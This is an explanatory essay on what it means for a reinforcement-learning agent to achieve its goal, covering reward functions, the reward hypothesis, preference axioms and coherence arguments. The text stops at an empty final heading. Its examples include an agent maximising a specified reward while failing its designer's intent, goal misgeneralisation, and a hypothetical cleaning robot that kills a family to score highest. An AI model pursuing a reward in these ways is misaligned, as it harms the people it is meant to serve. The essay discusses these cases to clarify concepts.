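# What it means for a reward-maximising agent to achieve its goal

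## Reward, goals and the senses of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play chess and Go, robots that handle objects and language models that solve mathematical problems. People usually describe these systems in terms of human purpose, saying that the agent has a goal and has achieved it when its reward is high.

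If an agent's goal is whatever it maximises, then "it achieved its goal" cannot be false. A robot that drives into a ditch would have achieved its goal, because the ditch would count as the goal, so the statement carries no information about how well the robot did. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey of attempts to define the idea, runs into the same circularity when it describes goals as what goal-directed systems push towards, because nobody has a settled formal account of a goal-directed system. Defining goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that one can model as maximising some utility function (a function that ranks outcomes by giving each a number) does not solve the problem, and *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raises this proposal only to reject it.

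When people talk about each other, they distinguish having a goal from achieving it. A bad Go player loses most games but, as *Focus* points out, seems no less goal-directed than a strong player who wins them. People can tell that the bad player is trying to win without looking at the score, and losing counts as failure because the player was trying to win.

### A world of two rooms

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the usual vocabulary in its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent observes a *state*, the situation it is in, and chooses an *action*. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. The agent chooses according to a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

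Take a world with two rooms, A and B, and an agent with two actions, "stay" and "move". The state is the room the agent is in. The reward is 1 for each step the agent spends in A and 0 for each step in B.

The agent's aim is to make the *return* large, that is, the sum of its rewards over time. This world never ends, so a plain sum would be infinite for an agent that stays in A, and equally infinite for one that first idles in B for a thousand steps. Discounting removes the difficulty. With a discount of 0.9, each reward counts for nine tenths of what it would have counted for one step earlier. An agent that starts in A and stays there has a return of

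G = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Five policies give these returns (for the coin toss, the average over many runs):

| Policy | Starting in A | Starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 10 | 9 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Always move | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Go to B and stay there | 1 | 0 |

The discount is part of the task. At a discount of 0, only the current step counts, so an agent in A gets a return of 1 whatever it does.

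It is tempting to read the 10 as a mark out of ten. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain why that is a mistake. They compare rewards to the words of a language: the number is notation, and it gets its meaning from the preference among policies that it expresses. Pay the agent 5 for a step in A and 4 for a step in B, and every return in the table rises by 40 while the order of the policies stays the same. An agent that sits in B for ever now has a return of 40. That is four times the score of a perfect agent in the original world, and the agent is doing as badly as it possibly can. (In a task that ends, such as a maze, adding a constant is less innocent, because it can pay the agent to linger.)

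### Intended, specified and learned goals

Suppose the agent is a hospital robot whose designer wants it to keep a patient company. This is the *intended goal*. The patient sleeps in A, so the designer writes the reward above, which gives 1 for each step in A. The *specified goal*, which the reward function rewards, is being in A. One night the nurses move the patient to B. The robot stays in A and earns its full return of 10. It has fully achieved the specified goal but failed at the intended one, because it left the patient alone.

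*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores each policy by both the human objective and the specified criterion, and notes that a difference between the two scores proves little by itself, since doubling every reward would produce one. The gap between the two goals is a defect only if some policy that maximises the specified criterion is unacceptable by the human requirements. Every reward-maximising policy is acceptable with the patient in A, but with the patient in B the only such policy abandons her.

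The *learned goal* is what the trained agent steers towards, if anything. Suppose every training run began in A, where the policy "always stay" earned 10 each time, and nothing in training pushed the robot to change it. If a technician then switches the robot on in B, it stays there and gets a return of 0 when 9 was available. If the patient happens to be in B that night, the robot is also doing what its designer wanted, but only by luck.

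One run cannot show which goal this robot learned. It may steer towards staying put, in which case it has succeeded completely, or it may steer towards A without having learned the way from B, in which case it has failed. A shortfall does not show that the goal was absent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that an agent that intends to reach a state may still depart from the best policy for reaching it, because training stopped too early, several goals competed, or the training environment differed a little from the real one.

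Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent remains competent but pursues something other than the training reward. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes this from both badly specified reward and incompetence. The distinction is clear in theory, but applying it requires knowing what the agent is pursuing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that training rewards an AI system for what it does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown.

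### States to reach and quantities to raise

*Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes the goal "be in A" from the goal "get as much discounted time in A as possible". A *target state* is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about. A *success metric* is a quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For an animal, the target state might be eating an ice cream, and the metric the value that its biological reward signal conveys when it does. For a reinforcement learning agent, the target states are the ones its learned policy leads it to pursue, and the metric is the output of the reward function.

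On this account, an agent usually acquires its target states by optimising the metric during training. After training stops, its target states can differ from the states that score well on the metric. If someone set the reward for room A to zero, a robot whose policy no longer changes would keep walking to A.

An agent either reaches a target state or doesn't, and once it has, nothing later can undo that. Human curiosity about a particular question works the same way. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who wonders how a splash of dark fluid came to be on a wall and stops wondering once the book explains it. The reader then goes back to the bookshop for another book rather than the same one. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a terminal state. A maze robot that earns 1 for escaping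 and 0 otherwise, with no discount, has the same return whether it gets out in ten steps or ten thousand.

A quantity to be maximised has no such finishing line, so an agent achieves it only to a degree, which depends on what was possible. In the two-room world, a return of 9 from a start in B is perfect, because the first step in B is unavoidable. A return of 9.1 from a start in A is higher but reflects worse performance, because the agent made one needless trip to B and came straight back. A fairer measure subtracts the worst attainable return from the agent's return, then divides by the difference between the best and worst attainable returns from the same start. The coin-tossing policy then scores (5.5 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.5 from A and 4.5 / 9 = 0.5 from B. Doubling the rewards or adding 4 to each doesn't change these scores. This measure requires knowing the best attainable return, which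 is trivial to find in the two-room world but unknown in chess.

One can also turn a quantity into something like a state by setting a threshold, so that any return above 8, say, counts as success. Abel and Ho list this kind of goal, *satisficing*, among the alternatives to ordinary reward maximisation. Somebody has to choose the threshold, so an agent's success depends partly on how low it is set.

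All this assumes, as standard reinforcement learning does, that the reward signal is what the agent is after. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that in animals and people the signal is instead evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximise, much as the signal from the retina is evidence about distance. If he is right, a creature could receive a strong reward signal without getting what it was after. He treats standard reinforcement learning as the special case in which the agent learns from the same number that it tries to maximise.

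### Writing down what "achieved" means

Engineers who want one agent to pursue many goals must specify what achieving each goal means. In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, the policy takes the current goal as an input alongside the state. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines such an agent's goal as a pair made up of a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, and a *goal-achievement function*, which measures progress and "defines what it means to achieve the goal".

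The simplest version gives a reward of 1 when the distance between the current state and the target is below a set margin, and 0 otherwise. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a function of this form and explains that the margin is needed because the chance of landing exactly on the target in a continuous space is zero. The function may also use only some features of the state. If the goal specifies a robot's position along only two of three axes, any position along the third is acceptable. Whether the robot "reached the goal" therefore depends on the margin and features a designer chose in advance, and two designers could judge the same movement differently.

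Goal-achievement functions can also take quite different forms. For an instruction such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", the function is a classifier that checks whether the state fits the sentence. When the goal is a weighted mix of several objectives, the agent maximises that mix and never finishes.

The opening puzzle also arises in hindsight learning, a training technique described in the same survey. Suppose a robot is sent to B but ends up in A. The algorithm relabels the run as an attempt to reach A, and the robot learns from it how to get to A. This is a sensible way to learn more from failed runs, but it can't be used to judge whether the robot succeeded, because every run would count as a success wherever it ended.

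### Three senses of success

The relabelled run is a case of *definitional success*, where the agent could not have failed because someone took the goal from the behaviour being judged. An everyday example is a man who walks around town with no plan, ends up at the harbour and announces that he was going there.

*Substantive success* is achieving a goal that one can identify independently of the behaviour, so that failure was possible. For example, a commuter sets out to catch the 8.15 train and catches it. She could have missed it, and anyone could have learned her goal from her ticket or a remark she made at breakfast.

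Maximising reward can be a definitional success or a real one. It is definitional if an observer watches the robot and then constructs a reward function that its behaviour maximises. If a designer wrote the function beforehand, a return of 10 is a real result, since the robot could have got 1. The textbook *Finite Markov Decision Processes* builds this independence into its definitions by placing the computation of reward outside the agent, on the grounds that it defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

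*Valuable success* is success that is good for someone, as when a nurse sets out to bring down a child's fever and the child feels better as a result. Substantive success is not always valuable. A burglar who opens a safe has achieved a goal he could have failed at, but the owner is worse off. Getting what a person wants may not be good even for them. Paul dfr, who wrote the post on the two notions of a goal, says in another comment that what someone desires is conceptually distinct from what is desirable, although economists often equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences.

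Two questions help separate these senses in any particular case. The first is what fixes the goal, which may be the designer's wish, the reward function, something inside the trained agent, or only an observer's description. The second is whether the agent could have failed. If no behaviour would have counted as failure, the agent succeeds by definition.

A goal can include the means of reaching an end as well as the end itself. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a walk to the park. If only arriving matters, every route is equivalent. If the walker also wants a coffee on the way, it matters whether the route passes the café. The textbook's advice, however, is to reward only the end. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game.

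Telling means from ends is harder when a system has to infer the goal from what people do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may prefer ice cream and be eating vegetables for her health. An assistant that guesses wrong will serve her the wrong food. The paper constructs an example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to very poor results, as measured by the person's true reward.

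The success metric in the LessWrong post measures success from the agent's perspective, not that of the person trying to direct the agent, as the post's author confirmed when a reader asked. The hospital robot in room A scores 10 by its reward function, while the patient in room B has no company. We also can't tell from the calculation whether a return of 10 is any good to the robot.

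## Turning a designer's task into a reward function

The designer of the hospital robot wanted company for a patient but wrote a reward for standing in room A. A reward for being in the patient's room would have avoided the patient's lonely night. But blaming the problem on careless writing assumes that a suitable reward function exists for any task a designer might have in mind. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook, stated this assumption in 2004, and researchers now call it the *reward hypothesis*: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

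In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the reward hypothesis through a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who tries to collect as much reward as he can, and she can tell him about the task only by choosing the reward. The paper separates the task from the signal that conveys it, and treats reward as the signal. Without this separation, the task would be whatever reward function Alice wrote, and she could never fail to convey it.

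The simplest kind of task in the paper is a *set of acceptable policies*. Alice marks every deterministic policy (a fixed choice of one action for each state) as acceptable or unacceptable. A reward function expresses her task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires all acceptable policies to have the same expected return.

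Alice may also want to express finer distinctions. In a grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, "reach the flag" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that waits harmlessly at the start, although Alice surely does. So the paper also considers tasks that rank policies from great to terrible, and tasks that rank whole runs. For example, Alice might most prefer runs that reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, followed by runs that reach a halfway point in under twenty.

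### A task that no reward conveys

The paper's main counterexample has two states and two actions. In a domestic version, Bob serves Alice's mother one drink every morning and one every evening. Alice wants her to have tea at one time of day and coffee at the other, but doesn't mind which she has when. The states are morning and evening, and they alternate whatever Bob serves.

Start on a morning, with a discount of 0.9. The mornings together carry a weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, and the evenings carry 0.9 + 0.9³ + … = 4.74. Write *m* for the reward for a morning drink and *e* for the reward for an evening one. The four policies then have these returns:

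- tea, then coffee: 5.26 *m*(tea) + 4.74 *e*(coffee)
- coffee, then tea: 5.26 *m*(coffee) + 4.74 *e*(tea)
- tea both times: 5.26 *m*(tea) + 4.74 *e*(tea)
- coffee both times: 5.26 *m*(coffee) + 4.74 *e*(coffee)

The values of the two acceptable policies (the first pair) have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, whatever rewards Alice chooses, because both sums contain the same four terms. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no reward on states and actions can convey the task.

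Some attempts show how it goes wrong:

| Policy (morning, evening) | Acceptable? | Pay 1 for morning tea and evening coffee | Pay 1 for any drink | Pay 1 for tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Yes | 10 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Coffee, tea | Yes | 0 | 10 | 4.74 |
| Tea, tea | No | 5.26 | 10 | 10 |
| Coffee, coffee | No | 4.74 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, the best policy is on Alice's list, so Bob will do something acceptable once he learns it. But the other acceptable policy ranks last, so until then the reward will steer him away from something Alice would have been happy with. Rewarding Bob for any drink makes all four policies tie.

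The last column applies if Alice is more relaxed and only wants her mother to get tea at least once a day. All three policies that include tea score higher than the one that doesn't. But the three can't all tie for best, so two cups of tea earn more reward than one even though Alice is indifferent between them.

The sums above assume that Bob's choices don't affect the next state, but Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express the task, whatever the discount and the rule for moving between states. An argument elsewhere in their paper explains why. An agent can get from any policy that isn't the best to a best one by changing its choice in one state at a time, with each change an improvement. If the acceptable policies outrank all the others, an agent that starts with an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable ones. But "tea, coffee" and "coffee, tea" differ in both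 states, and the only policies between them are unacceptable, so neither can be better than the other. If they tie for best, then "tea, tea" and "coffee, coffee" are also best, even though they are unacceptable.

Their general theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, there are pairs of an environment and a task for which no Markov reward function expresses the task. A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). Not every finite environment contains such a task, although Abel and Ho claim in an informal restatement that every one does. For example, in a world with one state and two actions, Alice can reward either action or both, which covers every set she could choose.

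The obstacle in the drinks example also arises for the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies are all-left, all-right, all-up and all-down. To see how common such tasks are, the 2021 paper sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets are unlike the tasks people give to machines, so these shares don't measure how often a real designer would face this obstacle.

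The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that takes Alice's task and environment and either returns a reward function that expresses the task or reports that none exists. Alice needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately, but no single reward function expresses them in all.

In one experiment, the researchers used the algorithm on the grid with the flag and the fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable set held two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, both steer at right angles to the intended direction and rely on a slip to carry the agent forward. A standard learning program soon found an acceptable policy when trained on the designed reward. When trained on the usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on a policy slightly different from the acceptable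 ones, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour. Bob solves the task when his policy is on Alice's list, regardless of his return, so the researchers scored both programs by how many choices separated them from the nearest acceptable policy.

### What a preference must be like

If reward can't express every task, the next question is exactly which tasks it can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer this for a broader notion of a goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, summarise Bowling and colleagues' interpretation of the hypothesis as two assumptions. The first is that a goal is a preference among possible outcomes. The second is that a reward function captures the goal if ranking agents by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by the outcomes they produce.

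An outcome here is a *history*, a finite record of what the agent observed and did, or a lottery over such histories. Because some environments never end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if its histories are preferred from some point onwards, even if they are not at first.

If the goal is a list of policies, an agent achieves it by carrying out a policy on the list. The paper's objection is that this requires very little intelligence. If the goal is a preference among histories, the agent has to work out which behaviour leads to the good ones. Some demands can't be expressed this way. Alice might insist on what Bob would do in a room he never enters, but two policies that differ only in that room produce identical histories, so no preference among histories can separate them.

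The theorem is that a Markov reward function can represent a preference if and only if the preference obeys five axioms. Four of them are the axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the modern theory of expected utility.

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of outcomes, the goal's holder either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A goal violates this if it involves things that its holder cannot compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses justice and mercy as a possible case, and *Three Dogmas* adds a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana would take the apple if it came with a penny, but a penny would probably not sway someone torn between justice and mercy.

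*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A diner who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple violates this requirement. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. Bowling and colleagues do not regard such a cycle as a coherent goal, so a designer loses little by accepting this restriction.

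*Independence* is more contentious. If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C must be better than a coin toss between B and C. Goals with a constraint can violate this. Suppose an autonomous taxi should earn as much as possible provided that it is not late on average, and it has three options:

- A earns £10 and arrives on time.
- B earns £30 and arrives ten minutes late.
- C earns nothing and arrives ten minutes early.

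A is better than B, because B breaks the constraint. Choosing between A and C by a coin toss earns £5 and is five minutes early, on average. Choosing between B and C the same way earns £15 and is on time, on average, so it satisfies the constraint and is better than the toss between A and C. Mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed the preference.

The same taxi can break *continuity*, which requires that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A earns £30 on time, B earns £20 on time, and C earns £40 ten minutes late. Any chance of C, however small, makes the average arrival late, so every such lottery is worse than B. With no chance of C, the outcome is A, which is better than B, so no lottery is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues construct a case of each kind from a task in which an agent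 chooses twice between two actions.

### The fifth axiom and the reward it produces

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time, *temporal indifference*, to get from a number for each whole history to a reward for each step. Let *u* be the number for a history, with *u* = 0 for the empty history in which nothing has happened yet. If the same first experience *t* comes before both A and B, the axiom requires that

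*u*(*t*, then A) − *u*(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)],

where γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier experience may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. Now put the empty history in place of B and call *u*(*t*) the reward *r*(*t*):

*u*(*t*, then A) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(A).

This is the usual definition of a return, the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, except that the discount may vary from one experience to another.

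Alice's wish about the drinks breaks the axiom. After tea in the morning, she prefers coffee to tea in the evening, so *u*(coffee) must be greater than *u*(tea). After coffee in the morning, she prefers tea, so *u*(tea) must be greater than *u*(coffee).

A goal that penalises risk can also require the agent to look back at earlier rewards. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and its designer wants a high average total with little variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second plan scores higher, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan attribute the exclusion of risk-sensitive goals to the independence axiom instead,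 citing the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which people's choices tend to violate that axiom.

Letting the reward depend on the past fixes the drinks example. If the evening state records what Bob served that morning, Alice can give him a reward of 1 for serving the other drink. More generally, the four older axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history, because at each step Alice can give Bob a reward equal to the amount by which *u* has just risen. But in general Bob, or whoever computes his reward, must then remember everything that has happened, which no real machine can do.

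Another repair is to make the reward several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward can characterise it. The drinks need only two scores, one for tea and one for coffee. The acceptable policies score 5.26 on one and 4.74 on the other, while the unacceptable ones score 10 and 0, so requiring at least 4.7 on both picks out exactly the policies Alice wants. But this requirement is a constraint, like the taxi's, and Bowling and colleagues note that gaining this expressive power means breaking at least one axiom.

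The theorem covers only the goal, so people don't have to behave consistently for it to apply. Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. A person may have a goal that satisfies the axioms and still pursue it badly.

### Whose preference it is

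The same paper distinguishes *subjective goals*, which the agent holds, from *objective goals*, which its designer holds. A subjective goal is a preference about the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can work out its reward from them. An objective goal is a preference about what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent can see, and the designer sends the agent the reward as a separate signal.

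The theorem applies to both the robot's history and the designer's, but the same behaviour can be judged differently under each. The hospital robot may have no sensor that detects the patient, in which case its history is the same whether or not the patient is in the room. The designer's history includes the patient's absence, so a designer whose preference is about the patient can rank two nights differently even though the robot's observations and actions were identical on both. To convey that preference, the designer has to base the reward on her own observations, and the robot learns of the difference only through the reward.

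### What a reward of 7 means

Bowling and colleagues also prove that the reward function for a given preference is unique up to a positive scale factor. One designer can therefore assign 7 where another assigns 700, and both reward functions can express the same preferences. Comparisons within one scheme can still be meaningful. If one experience earns 7 and another 3.5, the designer values the first twice as much as the second, relative to nothing happening.

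Adding a constant is not allowed here because the theorem compares histories of different lengths, and an extra 4 per step adds more to a long history than to a short one. The same effect caused the trouble in the maze.

When Abel and Ho compare rewards to words, they are borrowing a distinction from linguistics. The *syntax* of a language is the form of its expressions and the rules for combining them, and its *semantics* is what they mean. Reward belongs to the syntax of a goal, along with the rule that combines rewards across time and across chance, and the preference is the semantics. A sequence such as 2, −1, 0, 4 means nothing until someone has settled how the numbers combine. A discounted sum and a long-run average, for instance, can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. (On the rival view that reward is evidence of value, the signal would be informative in another way.)

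Two different reward functions can make the same behaviour best. Abel and Ho give the example of someone training for a marathon who adds a daily incentive for beating yesterday's time. If a faster day earns 1 point and a slower day loses none, the runner can alternate between slow and fast days and collect points indefinitely without getting any fitter. If a slower day loses as many points as the improvement earned, alternating earns no points overall. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that extra rewards must have this second form, a difference between a "potential" after the step and before it, or the best behaviour may change.

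Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Starting from rewards is convenient for computation, but the order matters a great deal for judging success. If Bob serves tea twice a day and an observer then writes a reward of 1 for each tea, Bob earns a perfect return of 10 but succeeds only by definition. If Alice settled her preference beforehand, Bob has failed, and no reward function written afterwards can make the two teas a success.

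A high reward therefore shows that an agent has really succeeded only if someone fixed a preference beforehand, and the success is only at the goal which that preference expresses. Writing a reward function in advance, with a rule for adding up the rewards, fixes a preference, much as a goal-achievement function does. But that preference may be the wrong one, as it was for the hospital robot, or it may rank every outcome equally. If Alice gives Bob a reward of 1 for any drink, he can't fail whichever drink he serves, even though she wrote the function beforehand.

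### Whether reward is enough

People sometimes confuse the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals that reward can represent, with a bolder claim about what an agent will have to become good at to pursue such a goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about their location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness needs to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them without damage and perhaps persuade young children to make less mess.

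Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, the designer has to write prohibitions, and check or extend them when a parakeet or a toddler joins the family. Glukhov accepts that prohibitions can be written into the reward, but argues that an intelligent person has to do it, and that the robot can't be left to discover by trial and error that killing is forbidden.

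Glukhov's robot undermines the phrase "success, as measured by maximising reward", which Silver and colleagues use for animals and machines alike. The robot gets the highest possible score for cleanliness by getting rid of the people who wanted a clean kitchen. This doesn't refute the claim about abilities, since the robot would need many abilities to do it. It doesn't refute the reward hypothesis either. If the family's preferences obey the five axioms, some reward function ranks a dirty kitchen with living children above a spotless one without them.

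Glukhov also objects that real objectives conflict, and that resolving the conflict usually requires knowledge from outside the agent's task. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) criticise the use of a single number. Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this by pointing out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But the weights set an exchange rate between the objectives, which the designer has to accept. Fining the taxi £1 for each minute of lateness is a valid reward, but the taxi will then accept ten minutes' delay for an extra £20, which the original constraint did not allow. If two values can't be compared, no such exchange rate exists. *Three Dogmas* recommends keeping reward as one of several languages for goals, and knowing what one gives up by using it.

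Reward usually both defines the task and guides the agent as it learns, which creates a further difficulty. *Reward Is Not Enough*, an online essay that shares Glukhov's title, imagines a deity designing a songbird's brain. Suppose the deity teaches the bird to sing by rewarding it more for better songs. If the same reward also drives the bird's decisions about when to practise and when to look for food, a poor singer gets the least encouragement to practise when it needs practice most. A reward may therefore rank finished songs correctly and still guide learning badly. Abel and colleagues set this problem aside in their 2021 theorem, which concerns only the ranking.

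TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects, more basically, that the claim in *Reward is enough* is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and rests on repeated assertion. Silver and colleagues concede that any behaviour can be encoded as the maximisation of a reward chosen to induce it, but say their claim is stronger, that a simple reward in a rich environment will produce abilities nobody specifically rewarded. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing in between, and discovered new opening sequences. Its designers fixed the reward before it played, and it could have lost. The squirrel is weaker evidence because observers attributed the reward to an animal whose behaviour they already knew.

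## A twitching robot that maximises a utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a machine can maximise a utility function perfectly without having a goal in any ordinary sense. His example was a robot that only twitches and doesn't appear to be pursuing anything.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the construction before disputing what follows from it. Take any history *h* and look up what the robot would do next. Then define

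*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot earns 1 at every step, which is the most that any policy could earn. With a discount of 0.9 its return is 10, and a robot that departed from this one's pattern for a single step would get less. (In a world that can end, the function must also pay nothing after the first departure. Otherwise a rival could skip a twitch that would end the world and go on collecting.)

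If the motor burns out and the twitching stops, the robot still hasn't failed, because *U* also assigns 1 to lying still from then on. But a burnt-out motor would be a loss to a robot designed to twitch as often as possible, and if that robot were clever, it would guard its power supply and collect spare parts.

An even simpler construction gives every outcome the same utility, so every policy is optimal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that anything then qualifies as an agent. They add that describing a thing this way makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This excludes a robot that twitches in the same way whatever happens. As written, though, the definition still allows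 the constant utility function, because a device whose behaviour varied for any reason would be optimal for it.

Shah was arguing against a line of thought about advanced AI that starts from *coherence arguments*, according to which anyone whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility can lose things they value and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of a woman whose preferences among an apple, a pear and a quince run in a circle, like the diner's. She will pay a little each time to swap her fruit for one she prefers, so after three swaps she has her first fruit back and less money. Some people concluded that a very capable AI system would avoid such losses, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue its goals relentlessly.

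The twitching robot is a counterexample to the last step, because it maximises expected utility without pursuing any goal. It also weakens the step before. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted the trip. If preferences can be about whole histories, the woman with the fruit can likewise say she wanted her swaps. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow such preferences, because they restrict only how preferences fit together, not what they are about.

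### What the two rooms allow

The inputs a utility function can take determine how empty the claim "it maximises something" is. The two-room world, where a robot can stay or move at each step, is small enough to show this exactly.

Suppose first that reward depends only on the room, with *a* for each step in A and *b* for each step in B, and that the robot always moves. Starting in A, it gets 5.26*a* + 4.74*b*. Staying in A would give 10*a*, which is more if *a* > *b*. Going to B and staying there would give *a* + 9*b*, which is more if *b* > *a*. So always moving is optimal only if *a* = *b*, in which case every other policy is optimal too. When reward is restricted in this way, the claim that the robot maximises reward can therefore be false.

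If the reward can also depend on the action, a designer can give a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying. "Always move" then earns 10 from either room, and any other policy earns less. The same method works for every rule that assigns one fixed action to each room.

Suppose a robot moves between rooms A and B by staying for two steps, moving on the third and repeating. In each room, it sometimes stays and sometimes leaves. If one action were better than the other in either room, the robot would be making a mistake whenever it took the worse one. A reward based on the current room and action can therefore make this behaviour optimal only by making all behaviour optimal. A utility function over whole histories can avoid this by assigning higher utility to staying at steps one and two and moving at step three.

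| Utility may depend on | Go to A and stay | Always move | Move every third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | Can be the only best policy | Ties only | Ties only |
| The room and the action | Can be the only best policy | Can be the only best policy | Ties only |
| The whole history | Can be the only best policy | Can be the only best policy | Can be the only best policy |

For this reason, several of Shah's critics proposed restricting utility to states of the world. This makes failure possible again, but it assumes that the agent cares about how the world turns out, which is close to assuming that it has a goal. The restriction also needs a rule about what counts as part of a state. If the robot has a counter that records its moves, and the counter is part of the world, a utility function over states can still reward moving.

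### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced algorithms for this and identified *degeneracy* as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always in that set.

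Suppose the program observes the robot go to A and stay there. Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B fit this behaviour, but so do 0.51 and 0.5, and so do 0 and 0. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, that gives 1 for A and −1 for B. This rules out the zero reward, but the robot's behaviour is no evidence that the difference between A and B is so large. And if the robot always moves, and the program considers only rewards for rooms, all the rewards that fit are tied, so the heuristic can't select one.

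More observation can help show what the robot values. It might value being in A, or it might value issuing the command "stay" while in A and "move" while in B. The robot behaves the same way in either case until a technician reverses the controls, so that "stay" moves it and "move" keeps it where it is. Once it has learned the new controls, a robot that values being in A will change its commands, while one that values the commands will keep issuing the same ones and end up in B.

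Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general result of this kind for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices partly random. An observer who sees such an agent pursue the same reward under two different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to an added constant. The result assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goal, so it doesn't apply to the bad Go player. Watching him lose on a second board doesn't by itself tell an observer whether he wanted to lose.

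### Revealed preference

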